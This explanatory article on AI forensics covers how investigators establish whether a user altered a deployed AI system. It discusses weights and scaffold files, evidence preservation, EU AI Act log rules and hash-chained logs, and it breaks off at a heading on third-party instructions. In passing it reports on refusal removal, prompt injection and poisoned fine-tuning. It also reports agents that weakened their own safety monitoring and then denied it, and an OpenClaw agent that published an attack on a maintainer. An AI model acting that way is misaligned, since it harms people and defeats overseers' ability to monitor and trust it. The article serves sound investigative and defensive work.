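# Detecting after an incident whether a user altered an AI system's behavior

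## What a user can change and what an investigation must establish

AI forensics is the investigation of AI systems after they have failed or done harm. One of its tasks is to find out whether the user had changed the system involved in an incident after its developer released it. Here, "user" means the person or company that controls the deployed system, and "developer" means the party that trained and released the model or supplied the system. A developer facing a claim usually has reason to say that the user altered the system, while the user usually has reason to say that it failed as supplied.

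In 2019, a Tesla running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, was in a fatal crash in Florida while its driver was looking for a phone he had dropped. Tesla said the driver alone was at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, "which overrode Autopilot" (Ars Technica, *Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict*). The jury held that Tesla bore significant responsibility because its technology had failed, even though the driver admitted he was wrong to be distracted (Fortune, 2025). The dispute was about whether Autopilot was still in charge, and nobody involved accused the driver of rewriting its software. Overriding a system is only one of several things people can mean when they say that a user changed how an AI system behaved.

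The term "AI forensics" comes from Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*. They defined it as the "scientific and legal tools, techniques, and protocols" for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence of failures in AI-enabled systems. They wanted the field to establish, among other things, what sequence of events led to a failure, whether anyone acted maliciously and which party was responsible. Much of the literature uses the term differently, to mean using AI to help investigators with ordinary digital evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, warn of this confusion and use the 2019 meaning.

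### The parts of a system and how a user can change them

A model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers set by training. A large language model has billions of them, stored in one or more files. The model alone only turns an input into an output. To make it an agent, a developer adds a scaffold, which includes standing instructions (the system prompt), tools such as a web browser or a command line, a memory, permissions and logs. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent adds a request to the text the model is working from, chooses a step, carries it out through a tool, and feeds the result back in before the next round. Even a plain chatbot has some of this scaffold. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who think they are talking directly to a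 model are also using a web interface, checks on the input and processing of the output. A car, drone or robot also has firmware, the software on the device that runs its sensors, motors and brakes.

Users can alter the weights if they hold the files, which in practice means that the developer published or delivered them. The most common method is fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Merging blends the weights of two or more models into one. Refusal removal, or abliteration, edits the weights so that the model stops declining harmful requests. A user can also run a different model in place of the supplied one, which may take no skill in an agent. OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined, keeps its choice of model in an ordinary settings file. Quantization also changes the weights, storing them at lower precision so that the model fits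 on a smaller machine. It rewrites the numbers throughout the file, usually without any intent to change what the model does, so a file that differs from the released one has not necessarily been tampered with.

Changes to the scaffold are easier still. OpenClaw's personality and safety boundaries are in a text file named SOUL.md, and anyone with a text editor and access to its folder can rewrite them. The settings file that selects the model also controls permissions and the messaging channels through which people reach the agent. The agent also changes the folder's contents, since it keeps its memory files there and deletes one of its start-up files after first use. Gruber and Hilgert found that edits the agent makes through its tools appear in the session transcript but a user's direct edits do not, which can help investigators determine who made a change.

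In the standard example of a user changing a device, the user is a company. In 2018 a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that Uber had disabled the factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own computer was driving (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Uber did this because Volvo's radars could have interfered with its own sensors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

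A user can also change what a system does without changing its software. An override, such as pressing the accelerator, takes precedence over the system's own decision. The wording of requests can have as large an effect. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (Booth, 2025) reported the company's answer that the death came from his "misuse" of ChatGPT and was "not caused" by it. OpenAI said he had circumvented protective measures and so broken the terms of use. The family's lawyer blamed the way the company had programmed the tool, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide*. Comparing model files would not help with such a dispute, because the evidence is in the conversation logs and the parties disagree about what a system ought to withstand.

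### Four questions

"Did the user alter it?" runs together several questions that need different evidence:

1. Which system was running when the harm occurred?
2. How did it differ from the reference copy, an authenticated copy of the model, software or firmware as released?
3. Who made the difference?
4. Did the difference cause the harm?

Answering one of these questions rarely answers the next. If the model on a user's machine exactly matches the reference copy at inspection, that shows little about the day of the incident, since the user may have restored the original afterward. In the Uber crash, the second and third questions were easy to answer because the emergency braking was off and Uber, the user in this case, had turned it off. The fourth was harder because Uber's own software had also failed. According to IEEE Spectrum's account of the later findings, the software repeatedly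 changed its classification of Herzberg and treated her as a new object each time, so it could not use her earlier path to predict a collision. Proof that Uber had turned off the braking therefore did not establish how much that change contributed to her death.

Edwards, McCullough and colleagues (2022), in *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics*, would have the investigator ask more specifically who modified the model, whether that person had authority to do so, what the modification was, and how far it moved the model from its original purpose. The question of authority is easy to overlook, but many licences allow fine-tuning, and a user who stays within the licence has altered the system without doing anything wrong.

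Some of the four questions are harder to answer than others. Staeves and colleagues assessed whether current methods are adequate for different pairings of question and evidence type. They concluded that established techniques can show whether someone replaced a model during deployment, but that linking an AI system's action to a particular user input requires techniques that do not yet exist. They add that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether someone introduced a trait deliberately or it emerged by accident in training. If they are right, answering the third question requires evidence from outside the model, such as accounts, access records and file histories.

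### Rival explanations

An investigator who looks only for an alteration by the user will probably find one, because most deployed systems differ from the released version in some respect. The finding is informative only when the investigator compares five possible explanations for the incident: the system failed as supplied, the user changed it, a third party changed it, the developer updated it, or the agent changed itself.

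Edwards and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a classifier to advise whether patients need surgery. After working well for some time, the classifier starts giving bad advice, and several patients die. Someone may have replaced the model or gradually poisoned it with bad data, or it may have contained dormant malicious behavior from the start. The possible innocent causes are an update to a software library, a fault in the preparation of input data after a code change, and new input features that made the model less accurate. Replacing or poisoning the model would require an intruder or a disloyal insider, while dormant malicious behavior would be the responsibility of whoever supplied the model. Either the developer or the hospital's own technicians could have updated the library, and the resulting bad advice might be the same.

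An AI system can fail as supplied, without a planted defect or an attack. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat this as the null hypothesis, since a model working exactly as built can produce a harmful output. Third parties can change an agent's behavior without touching the software, by hiding instructions in a web page or e-mail that it will read (prompt injection) or by corrupting the store of documents it consults. A developer that hosts a model may update it without notice, so that the same request gets a different answer from one day to the next.

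Change by the agent itself is the least familiar of the five, although *AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) already listed self-learning, along with alteration by the owner, as a reason it is hard to relate an event to a particular AI system. The problem has become more pressing now that agents keep memories and revise their own tools. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how a bad entry in an agent's memory may have no effect until a later task retrieves it. The harm can therefore occur weeks after the change, and the last person to use the system may have had no part in either.

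These explanations are hard to separate from the outside. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that oversteps its task out of helpfulness, one whose goal has silently drifted, and one that an attacker is using to extract data: all three may produce similar surface behaviour. Rerunning the incident is less help than one would hope, since the same input to the same agent need not produce the same actions twice. Nor do the explanations exclude one another. The Florida jury put 67% of the responsibility on the driver, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), and still found against the company. (The smaller sum is Tesla's part of the damages.)

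### Identity checks and error rates

A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, so comparing hashes is a quick way to test whether two copies are identical. Edwards and colleagues recommend that organisations store the hashes of their working models offline and compare them regularly with those of the models in use. A mismatch shows only that the files differ, since both quantization and refusal removal change the hash. A digital signature also shows who signed the file. The developer signs the file or its hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this version. Without a signature or some equivalent, a user and a developer can each produce a "reference copy" and accuse the other of having the wrong one.

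Most other tests are statistical, and two quantities describe how far to trust them. The false positive rate is how often a test reports a change, or a match, where there is none. At a rate of 1%, a test will flag about ten of every thousand untouched models. Baggili and Behzadan tie the new field to the *Daubert* guidelines, under which United States courts consider, among other things, whether a forensic method has a known error rate. A likelihood ratio states how much more probable a finding is under one explanation than under another. A hash mismatch shows with certainty that a file differs from the original, but it is about as probable if the user quantized the model as if the user removed its refusals. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and the mismatch does little to distinguish between those two explanations.

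### What the investigator can reach

How fully an investigator can answer the four questions depends on their access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels. White-box access includes the weights, and ideally the training data and the records of how the model was made. Grey-box access covers the logs, prompts, settings and document stores around the model, but not its internals. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. The level depends on what a person holds, not on who they are, and access is often incomplete. An investigator may have the weights without the training data, for example, or the logs without the system prompt.

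An invented case illustrates the difference. A financial advisory firm runs an assistant built on another company's model. The assistant has access to a document store, customer histories and a transaction tool restricted by policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document, prompt injection, a model update or a weakness in the transaction tool's controls.

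The model's provider has white-box access. It uses a technique that estimates which training examples pushed the model towards a given output, and traces the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade this finding as high confidence. The firm has grey-box access. It compares prompts, documents, tool records and policy logs, and finds that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the policy checks ran as configured. This narrows the possible causes without identifying the right one, and they grade it as medium confidence. The regulator starts with transcripts and a reported version number, then learns that the provider has already updated the model. It builds a surrogate model that imitates the original. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the result as low confidence: the regulator can show that the harmful behaviour was systematic,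 but not whether the fault lay in the model or its inputs.

The grades are the two researchers' judgement, not measured error rates, and the researchers describe the white-box techniques as indicators that are often approximate and hard for anyone else to reproduce. Disputes about alteration are harder still. In this example the provider has the best access to the evidence but also has a stake in the outcome, and a finding of "poisoned fine-tuning data" does not by itself show who poisoned it. When a model's weights are public, the user can instead be the one who holds the altered file and all the logs, while the developer may have only a complaint and its own reference copy. Some evidence is also lost sooner than the rest, so what the injured party could have obtained may be gone before anyone asks for it.

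Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the field's methods and tools "immature relative to the stakes", and say nobody has yet evaluated their own workflow across a body of real investigations. Staeves and colleagues consider AI forensics "not uniformly immature". They say established methods mostly work for the documents, deployment records and version histories around a model, but that the model itself is harder to examine and should often be left until last. They checked their scheme against the public file on the Uber crash and counted 30 pieces of AI-related evidence, most of them policies, procedures and documentation. This single case involved a car rather than a language model, but it supports their advice to begin with the ordinary records.

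## Securing the evidence and finding which model was running

An AI system left running after an incident keeps changing. An agent adds to its memory, new log entries push out old ones, and an automatic update may replace the software in dispute. The investigator therefore has to preserve the system's state before examining it. The usual procedure is:

1. Isolate the system. Cut its network connection so that nobody can update, instruct or wipe it remotely, but leave the power on, because switching it off destroys whatever exists only in memory.
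2. Capture what will vanish soonest.
3. Copy the storage bit by bit, which also picks up the remains of deleted files.
4. Compute a hash of every copy, and check it again during the analysis.
5. Record who handled each item, when, and what they did with it (the chain of custody).
6. Ask the developer in writing to keep its own records.

The letter to the developer comes last in the list but should go out on the first day, since the developer may be about to update the model or delete old logs. Investigators should run any tests on a copy, because starting an agent writes new entries to its logs and memory.

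A matching hash shows that a copy has not changed since someone computed the hash, but not whether the data changed before then. If the user kept the machine for a week after the incident, even a perfect custody record doesn't cover that week. Some evidence also keeps changing after the investigator copies it, such as an assistant's document store, which changes whenever someone adds a document. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend time-stamped snapshots of the store, the logs and the configuration, on the understanding that each shows the system only at the moment of copying.

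### What disappears first

Digital investigators have long worked to an "order of volatility", which the internet guideline RFC 3227 describes: collect the shortest-lived evidence first, starting with processor state and memory and ending with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a version for AI systems with nine levels, from most to least volatile:

1. **Accelerator memory** is the working state of the chips that run the model. The next request may overwrite it, and recovery usually requires monitoring tools installed before the incident.
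2. **The assembled context window** is the full text the model received for one request, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents. Unless the system logged it, it is usually lost with the request.
3. **Network and tool traffic** can be recovered only if someone was already capturing it.
4. **Host memory** holds the state of the serving program and the agent framework. Ordinary memory forensics can copy it, but current tools are poor at interpreting AI frameworks' data.
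5. **Serving and inference logs** cover requests, responses and the routing of requests to models. They are usually easy to recover if anyone turned logging on.
6. **Document stores** that the model searches are recoverable but keep changing.
7. **Agent records** include past tool calls and accumulated memory, where the scaffold saves them.
8. **Model weights and checkpoints** (copies saved during training) are stable and easy to copy for whoever holds them.
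9. **Training data and the record of how the model was made** are the most stable, and usually stay with the developer.

Their rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even when more durable evidence would prove more.

If the person holding the weights has a motive to hide an alteration, the investigator should copy the weights and settings files as soon as memory has been saved. The list ranks evidence by how fast it is lost in normal operation, and weights are rarely lost that way. But a user who has installed an altered model can delete it or put the original back in the time it takes to copy a file.

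Dehghantanha and Homayoun also note that the evidence best able to explain an incident is often the hardest for the injured party to get. The first three levels are often available only if someone set up logging or monitoring in advance. The last two would help most in showing whether the developer's training caused the behaviour, but the developer, who may be the defendant, usually holds them. No standard procedure exists for getting a provider to disclose them, so an outsider depends on cooperation or a legal order.

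### Records around the model

Much of the evidence about which model was running is in ordinary business records. Staeves and colleagues catalogue the traces an AI system leaves, which they call artifacts, under seven stages: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, model integration, deployment, and use. They deliberately left the stages unordered so that investigators would search all of them, regardless of where they suspect wrongdoing.

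To check whether someone replaced a model during deployment, investigators would look at the deployment pipeline (the scripts that install new versions), the hosting agreements, the packaged software and any compressed copies of the model. The party that shipped the system and the party that received it may both have copies of most of these, and a difference between the copies can be essential evidence. Backups and version histories show what the system looked like on a given date. Configuration files show which outside services it connected to, which may include a hosted model. Hosting companies typically also keep usage and billing records, which may be the only evidence left if investigators can't access the model itself.

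The catalogue leaves out records from the end of a system's life, such as deletion logs, backup expiry records and certificates of destruction. Staeves and colleagues excluded these because they mostly concern deliberate destruction of evidence, which was outside their scope. In a dispute over alteration, the first request for documents should include them, since a deletion on the day after the incident needs explaining. The catalogue is drawn from published literature, so a real system may well leave traces it does not list.

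### Models on the user's own machine

When a user runs a downloaded model, most of the evidence may be on one computer. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) examined three popular programs for running models locally, Ollama 0.11.8, LM Studio 0.3.24 and llama.cpp build b6316, each on Windows 11 and Ubuntu Linux 24.04. Ollama and LM Studio both use llama.cpp as their engine.

Murtuza started with clean virtual machines and copied their disks, then installed the software, downloaded models and copied the disks again. Comparing the copies showed which files each program had created. To have text to search for, Murtuza used a fixed script of ten prompts, some containing unique keywords, and captured memory while the chats were running. After a normal shutdown, Murtuza checked how much of the conversation was still on disk.

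| | Ollama | LM Studio | llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model | Manifest files with a hash for each part of the model; server log of models loaded | Folders named after the model's publisher; model named in each chat file | Model files wherever the user put them; path in the command history |
| Settings and custom instructions | Modelfile, environment variables, service file | Preset files, including unsaved drafts | Command history |
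| Prompts recovered from disk | All those typed at the command line | All ten, with the model's replies | Those typed as part of the launch command |
| Not recovered from disk | Replies; prompts sent by other programs | Nothing missing in this test | Everything typed in interactive mode |

These traces differ in how well they identify a model. Ollama names each stored part of a model after its hash, so an investigator can recompute the hash to check whether the part has changed since Ollama stored it. An altered model imported into Ollama also gets a valid hash, so the investigator needs the reference copy's hashes to confirm that the model is the developer's. In LM Studio, the folder path keeps the publisher's name even if the user renames the model file, so a publisher other than the developer is a useful lead.

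All three programs use model files in the GGUF format, whose header records the model's architecture, size, quantization level and vocabulary. A fine-tuned copy, or one with its refusals removed, will often match the original on all four, so Murtuza's claim that these data can "precisely fingerprint a model" is too strong for disputes about alteration.

Finding a model file on a disk also does not show that the model was running when the harm occurred. Timestamped records are better evidence. Ollama's server log can show when a model was loaded. The name of each LM Studio chat file includes the time the session began, to the millisecond, and its contents identify the model. If the user has deleted the logs of LM Studio or Ollama, Windows Prefetch files can still show that the program ran.

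The recovered records may be incomplete. Ollama's history file contains the user's prompts but not the model's replies, so it can't show whether the model answered as its developer intended. The server log may contain both, but only if the user had turned on detailed logging. For llama.cpp in interactive mode, the only sources may be memory and the swap file, where the operating system stores some of the contents of memory on disk. LM Studio's chat files may not match what the model received, because the program reformats each prompt before passing it on. The final text appears in a live log that disappears unless the user saves it.

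Murtuza assumed an investigator with full access to the machine and a user who had not encrypted the disk, shredded files or run everything from a USB stick. A user who wants to hide a model has easier options, such as storing it on an external drive, switching off Ollama's log or deleting LM Studio's chat files. Searching the whole disk for the bytes that begin every GGUF file will find renamed or moved models, but not those on a drive the investigator does not have. Murtuza also suggests that choosing llama.cpp may indicate technical sophistication and awareness of forensics, but this is weak evidence of concealment because many people use llama.cpp for its speed and modest hardware needs.

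Ten prompts on a clean machine are enough to show that recovery is possible, but not to give an error rate, which a court might ask for. File locations also change between versions. LM Studio split its model folders in version 0.3.16, and Murtuza's table gives the tested version as 0.3.24 but names an installer for 0.2.22. An investigator should therefore repeat the comparison with the exact version on the seized machine. The study shows where to find a model and its instructions, but Murtuza left the traces of fine-tuning to future work. This is the most serious gap for disputes about alteration, because the study doesn't show where to look for signs that the user trained the model on that computer.

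### Models the developer hosts

With a hosted model, the user's machine may hold a record of the conversation, but the model runs on the provider's servers. By the time an investigation begins, the provider may have updated or retired the version that produced the harm, and tests of the current version may reveal little about the earlier one. The product's name is not enough to identify the model that answered, because a provider can route requests to different models under the same name.

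Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise an investigator with only outside access to save complete, timestamped transcripts and any version number the service reported, and to request disclosure early. A useful request would cover the model weights, system prompt and filters in use at the time, and the routing records for the specific conversations. Without these records, neither a user who suspects that an update caused the harm nor a developer who denies it has much evidence to offer. A signed record tying each answer to a model version (attestation) would help, but only if it was made when the answer was given.

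### What the EU AI Act requires

Logs are available after an incident only if someone decided beforehand to keep them. The European Union's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, which include systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III), and AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws (Annex I). The Act calls the developer the "provider" and a user acting professionally the "deployer".

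Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider and the authorities. Article 73 requires the provider to report and investigate the incident. The provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

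This last duty is narrower than a ban on changing the system. The provider may make changes once it has told the authorities, and the duty falls on the deployer only if the deployer cannot reach the provider. So a company that reinstalls the original model the morning after an accident may not have broken Article 73. The six-month minimum is also short for a lawsuit, or for an agent whose memory was corrupted long before anyone noticed the harm.

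Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. It did not postpone Article 73, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. A provider may have to report an incident today even though it was not required to keep the logs that would explain it. The reporting duty is also uncertain in practice, because the amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

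Many systems will be exempt from the logging duties even after those dates. If a provider lawfully put one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, later units of the same type are exempt too, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The duties do not apply to cars because separate vehicle legislation governs them. The European Union has told the European Commission to add matching requirements on log retention and incident reporting to the rules for machinery, which includes many robots. Those requirements are to apply by 2 August 2028.

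The amendments also let the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order a company under its supervision to keep any data and documents the office considers necessary for checking compliance with the Act. The office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as is the case with the best-known chatbots. An injured person cannot issue such an order but can complain to the office, which may then issue one.

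## Examining an agent's instructions, settings and logs

A language model computes each reply from its weights and the text it receives. In an agent, that text includes standing instructions that the scaffold adds to every conversation, so changing one sentence of them changes the input to every later reply. According to OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, the program injects SOUL.md, the file that describes the agent's character, into normal sessions, "so it has real weight". If a user deletes an instruction to ask before publishing anything, the agent may start publishing without asking, even though the hash of the model file still matches the developer's. An investigator therefore needs earlier versions of the instructions and settings, and evidence of who edited them.

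### What OpenClaw keeps on disk

Gruber and Hilgert located this evidence by comparing disk copies, as Murtuza did for models run locally. They first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. They then installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a Debian Linux virtual machine and copied the whole disk after each action, such as setting up the agent or sending it a request. A script listed every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed since the previous copy. The researchers filtered out changes caused by the operating system's background activity, then checked the contents of the remaining files against what they had typed.

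Apart from the runtime logs, almost everything was in a hidden folder called .openclaw:

| File or folder | Contents |
|---|---|
| openclaw.json | Choice of model, permissions, messaging channels |
| openclaw.json.bak, .bak.1 and so on | Earlier versions of those settings |
| SOUL.md and other text files in the workspace folder | Character, safety boundaries, facts about the user, long-term memory |
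| workspace/memory | Daily notes the agent keeps |
| sessions | Transcripts of messages, tool calls and their results, and changes of model |
| cron | Scheduled tasks and a record of each run |
| /tmp/openclaw (outside the main folder) | Runtime logs |

Each backup of the settings contains the date of its last change. An investigator can estimate which settings were in force at the time of an incident by taking the latest version dated before it. Suppose an agent deleted a customer's files on 6 March, and the surviving versions date from 2 and 7 March. The 2 March version is the best estimate of what the agent was permitted to do. If the 7 March version is stricter, someone tightened the permissions after the harm, and inspecting only the current settings would give the wrong answer. The method is approximate, and the user can also edit the backups, since they are ordinary files.

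The backups cover only the settings file, so the investigator has to use the transcripts to trace changes to SOUL.md and the memory files. When the agent reads or edits a file through its tools, the transcript records the operation and the text involved, and the investigator can often recover earlier versions from it. The transcript doesn't record the user's direct edits, but it can contain indirect evidence of them. If the agent wrote one version of a file on Monday and read a different one on Wednesday, and no tool call in between explains the difference, the change came from outside the agent.

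An edit in the transcript shows that the agent made the change, but not whether the user asked for it. The investigator has to trace the edit back to what prompted it, which could be a message, a scheduled task, a memory entry or the agent's own earlier reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it started itself, and those that can't be classified. Even a harmless request can lead an agent to change its standing instructions. When they asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md, its list of periodic duties. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while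 carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it.

The label "user" on a message can also be misleading. OpenClaw's main agent can pass part of a job to a temporary helper, whose transcript labels the main agent's instructions as user messages. An investigator who overlooks this could attribute the software's instructions to a person. Telegram messages are easier to attribute because their headers contain the sender's name and account number.

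### Gaps in the record

The runtime logs are the first of these records to be lost. OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old when its logging starts or someone changes the logging settings. Restarting the agent two days after an incident can therefore destroy the logs of that incident.

The text the model received is harder still to recover. OpenClaw assembles it for each request from the instructions, memory, tool descriptions and conversation, and does not save the result. An index file may list the workspace files that were included, but sometimes only for the latest request. In long conversations, OpenClaw replaces older messages with a summary, so the model may no longer have had the exact wording of an earlier instruction. The transcript marks where this happened. It may also contain the model's reasoning, but only in the form the provider returned, which for many leading models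 is a summary. Gruber and Hilgert warn that such summaries do not always mention what influenced the answer.

Their study covers one version of fast-changing software on one operating system, and they examined only the disk.

An investigator can check the logs against the transcript because every tool call has an identifier that appears in both. If the log shows that a call started and finished but the transcript has no such call, someone may have removed it from the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert list this mismatch as a possible sign of tampering. A call that appears only in the transcript usually doesn't indicate tampering, because the program itself deletes old logs.

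Investigators first need to rule out innocent explanations for a missing tool call. Helpers and some scheduled tasks have their own transcripts, so the call may be in another file. OpenClaw also renames deleted transcripts instead of erasing them. Some agent software also fails to record events properly. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, exactly as released, and in 19 of 28 runs its records lacked tool calls that the model had made. SWE-agent rejects some replies, such as those with several tool calls at once, and records neither the reply nor the rejection, leaving a file that looks complete.

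### Hash-chained logs

A hash chain makes later changes to a log easier to detect. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash covers both that code and the new event. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a permission system for agents, describes a log of this kind with numbered entries. A three-entry chain might look like this, with invented codes much shorter than real ones:

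| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User sets payments to "ask first" | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | User sets payments to "allow" | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | Agent pays €9,000 to a new account | 7be2 | d093 |

Suppose the user wants to hide the second entry. If they change "allow" to "ask first", the entry no longer produces the hash 7be2. If they delete the entry, the third one refers to a hash that no remaining entry has. A more careful forger would change the second entry and then recompute its hash and every later one, which makes the chain consistent again. To guard against this, the software can either mix a secret key into each hash, so that nobody without the key can compute a valid one, or regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. A rewritten chain would end in a hash other than d093, so it would not match the outside copy.

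*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of the first defence on logs of ten entries, with 100 trials for each of five kinds of tampering: changing an entry, deleting one, swapping two, forging a hash, and forging a hash while adjusting the next entry to match. The check detected the tampering in all 500 trials. But the forger in these trials did not have the key, which a user who runs the agent on their own machine may well have.

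The deletion trials also removed an entry from the middle of the log. Deleting entries from the end is harder to detect. If the user removes the third entry above, which records the payment, the first two still form a valid chain. Only a copy of the latest hash or the number of entries, kept outside the log, would reveal the loss.

A chain also doesn't reveal entries that were false when the software wrote them. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the records of aider, another coding agent, and made the program falsify those records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28. A hash chain is evidence that nobody has changed a log's entries, but not that the log has an entry for every relevant event. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls the first property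 integrity and the second completeness.

To test whether an agent's record is complete, the investigator needs a second record that the agent's software did not write. Dai and colleagues logged, from outside that software, everything that passed between it and the model, every program it started and every file it changed. In one set of tests with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier set, panels of three human readers who had only the agent's record noticed 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered records.

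None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps such a second record. In practice, the investigator has to find one that someone else happened to keep, such as a mail server's delivery log, a bank's payment records or the model provider's copies of its exchanges with the agent.

### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, closed the proposal. According to Willison (2026), the OpenClaw agent running the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh's series about the affair on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes a 1,100-word attack on his reputation. The agent, known as MJ Rathbun, later posted an apology.

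Nobody knew who was running the agent. Shambaugh asked for help with the forensics, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The record showed activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The hostile post appeared eight hours into that period.

One person could hardly have done all this by hand, so the activity record is good evidence against a human impostor. But the post took only an hour or two of the 59 hours, and Shambaugh accepted in an interview with the Casualty Actuarial Society that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time. The record is weak evidence about whether the user ordered the attack, because an agent left alone would have produced much the same activity as one told to attack him.

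The user came forward anonymously about six days after the post, as "Rathbun's Operator". They described the project as a social experiment in whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had run OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. They said they gave it very little guidance, in messages such as "you respond, dont ask me", and did not order the post or read it before it was published. They also published what they said was the agent's SOUL.md.

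Shambaugh compared that file with OpenClaw's default. The default opens by describing the agent as "becoming someone", while Rathbun's version reads "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" The advice to have opinions has become "Have strong opinions", and new headings include "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The file is a short character description in plain English and contains no jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training).

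Such a comparison requires the default file from the time of the incident, because OpenClaw has since reworded it. Rathbun's file probably inherited the sentence "An assistant with no personality is a search engine with extra steps," since almost the same sentence appears in rustyclaw_core's *soul.rs*, a file in a related program modelled on the OpenClaw template. Compared only with OpenClaw's current *SOUL.md template*, the sentence looks like a small edit. The current template also has a line instructing the agent to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for. Rathbun's file has no such line, but an investigator would need the February template to know whether someone had removed it.

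Shambaugh gave odds for three accounts of the post:

- **75% that the agent acted on its own.** It published long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them, and their style was typical of AI. The operator's statement had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts had straight ones, which suggests two different writers. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not fit a campaign of trolling.
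- **20% that the operator ordered or approved the post.** The operator was anonymous, could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours, and may have invented the SOUL.md. Nobody outside had any logs beyond the activity on GitHub.
- **5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI.** No agent was known to have made such an attack before, and one study had estimated that 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came from people pretending to be agents.

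Shambaugh, whom the post attacked, based these odds on his own judgement rather than a tested method. The 75% covers both the possibility that the operator wrote a combative SOUL.md and the possibility that the agent made the file combative over time. He did not estimate these separately, so the odds do not show who wrote the file's decisive lines. He thought the truth was probably a mixture of the two.

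There is evidence that both a person and the agent wrote parts of the file. "Your a" and "1st ammendment" look like a person's mistakes, and the operator had a reason to understate their own role. But other lines read like AI writing, and the default file includes an invitation for the agent to update it. The operator said they did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared, and that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, where it could have picked up ideas.

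A third possibility is that the operator used a prompt from OpenClaw's documentation, which users can paste in to have the agent rewrite its own SOUL.md. The prompt includes the instruction to stop hedging everything with "it depends" and "commit to a take", and Rathbun's file has nearly the same words. If so, the operator requested the change, the agent made it, and OpenClaw supplied much of the wording. The prompt was online by July 2026, but if it was written after February, the resemblance must have another explanation.

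The evidence that could have settled the question was on the operator's virtual machine. If the agent had added the lines through its tools, its transcripts should contain the edits, and the messages just before them would show whether the operator had asked for a change. If the transcripts were complete and contained no such edit, the operator would be the most likely author. Shambaugh had publicly asked for the file's history, but the operator published only a version of the text. The agent also posted a copy, which matches the operator's except that it lacks the last several lines. The match is weak corroboration because the operator could also post to the agent's blog.

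### Instructions from third parties

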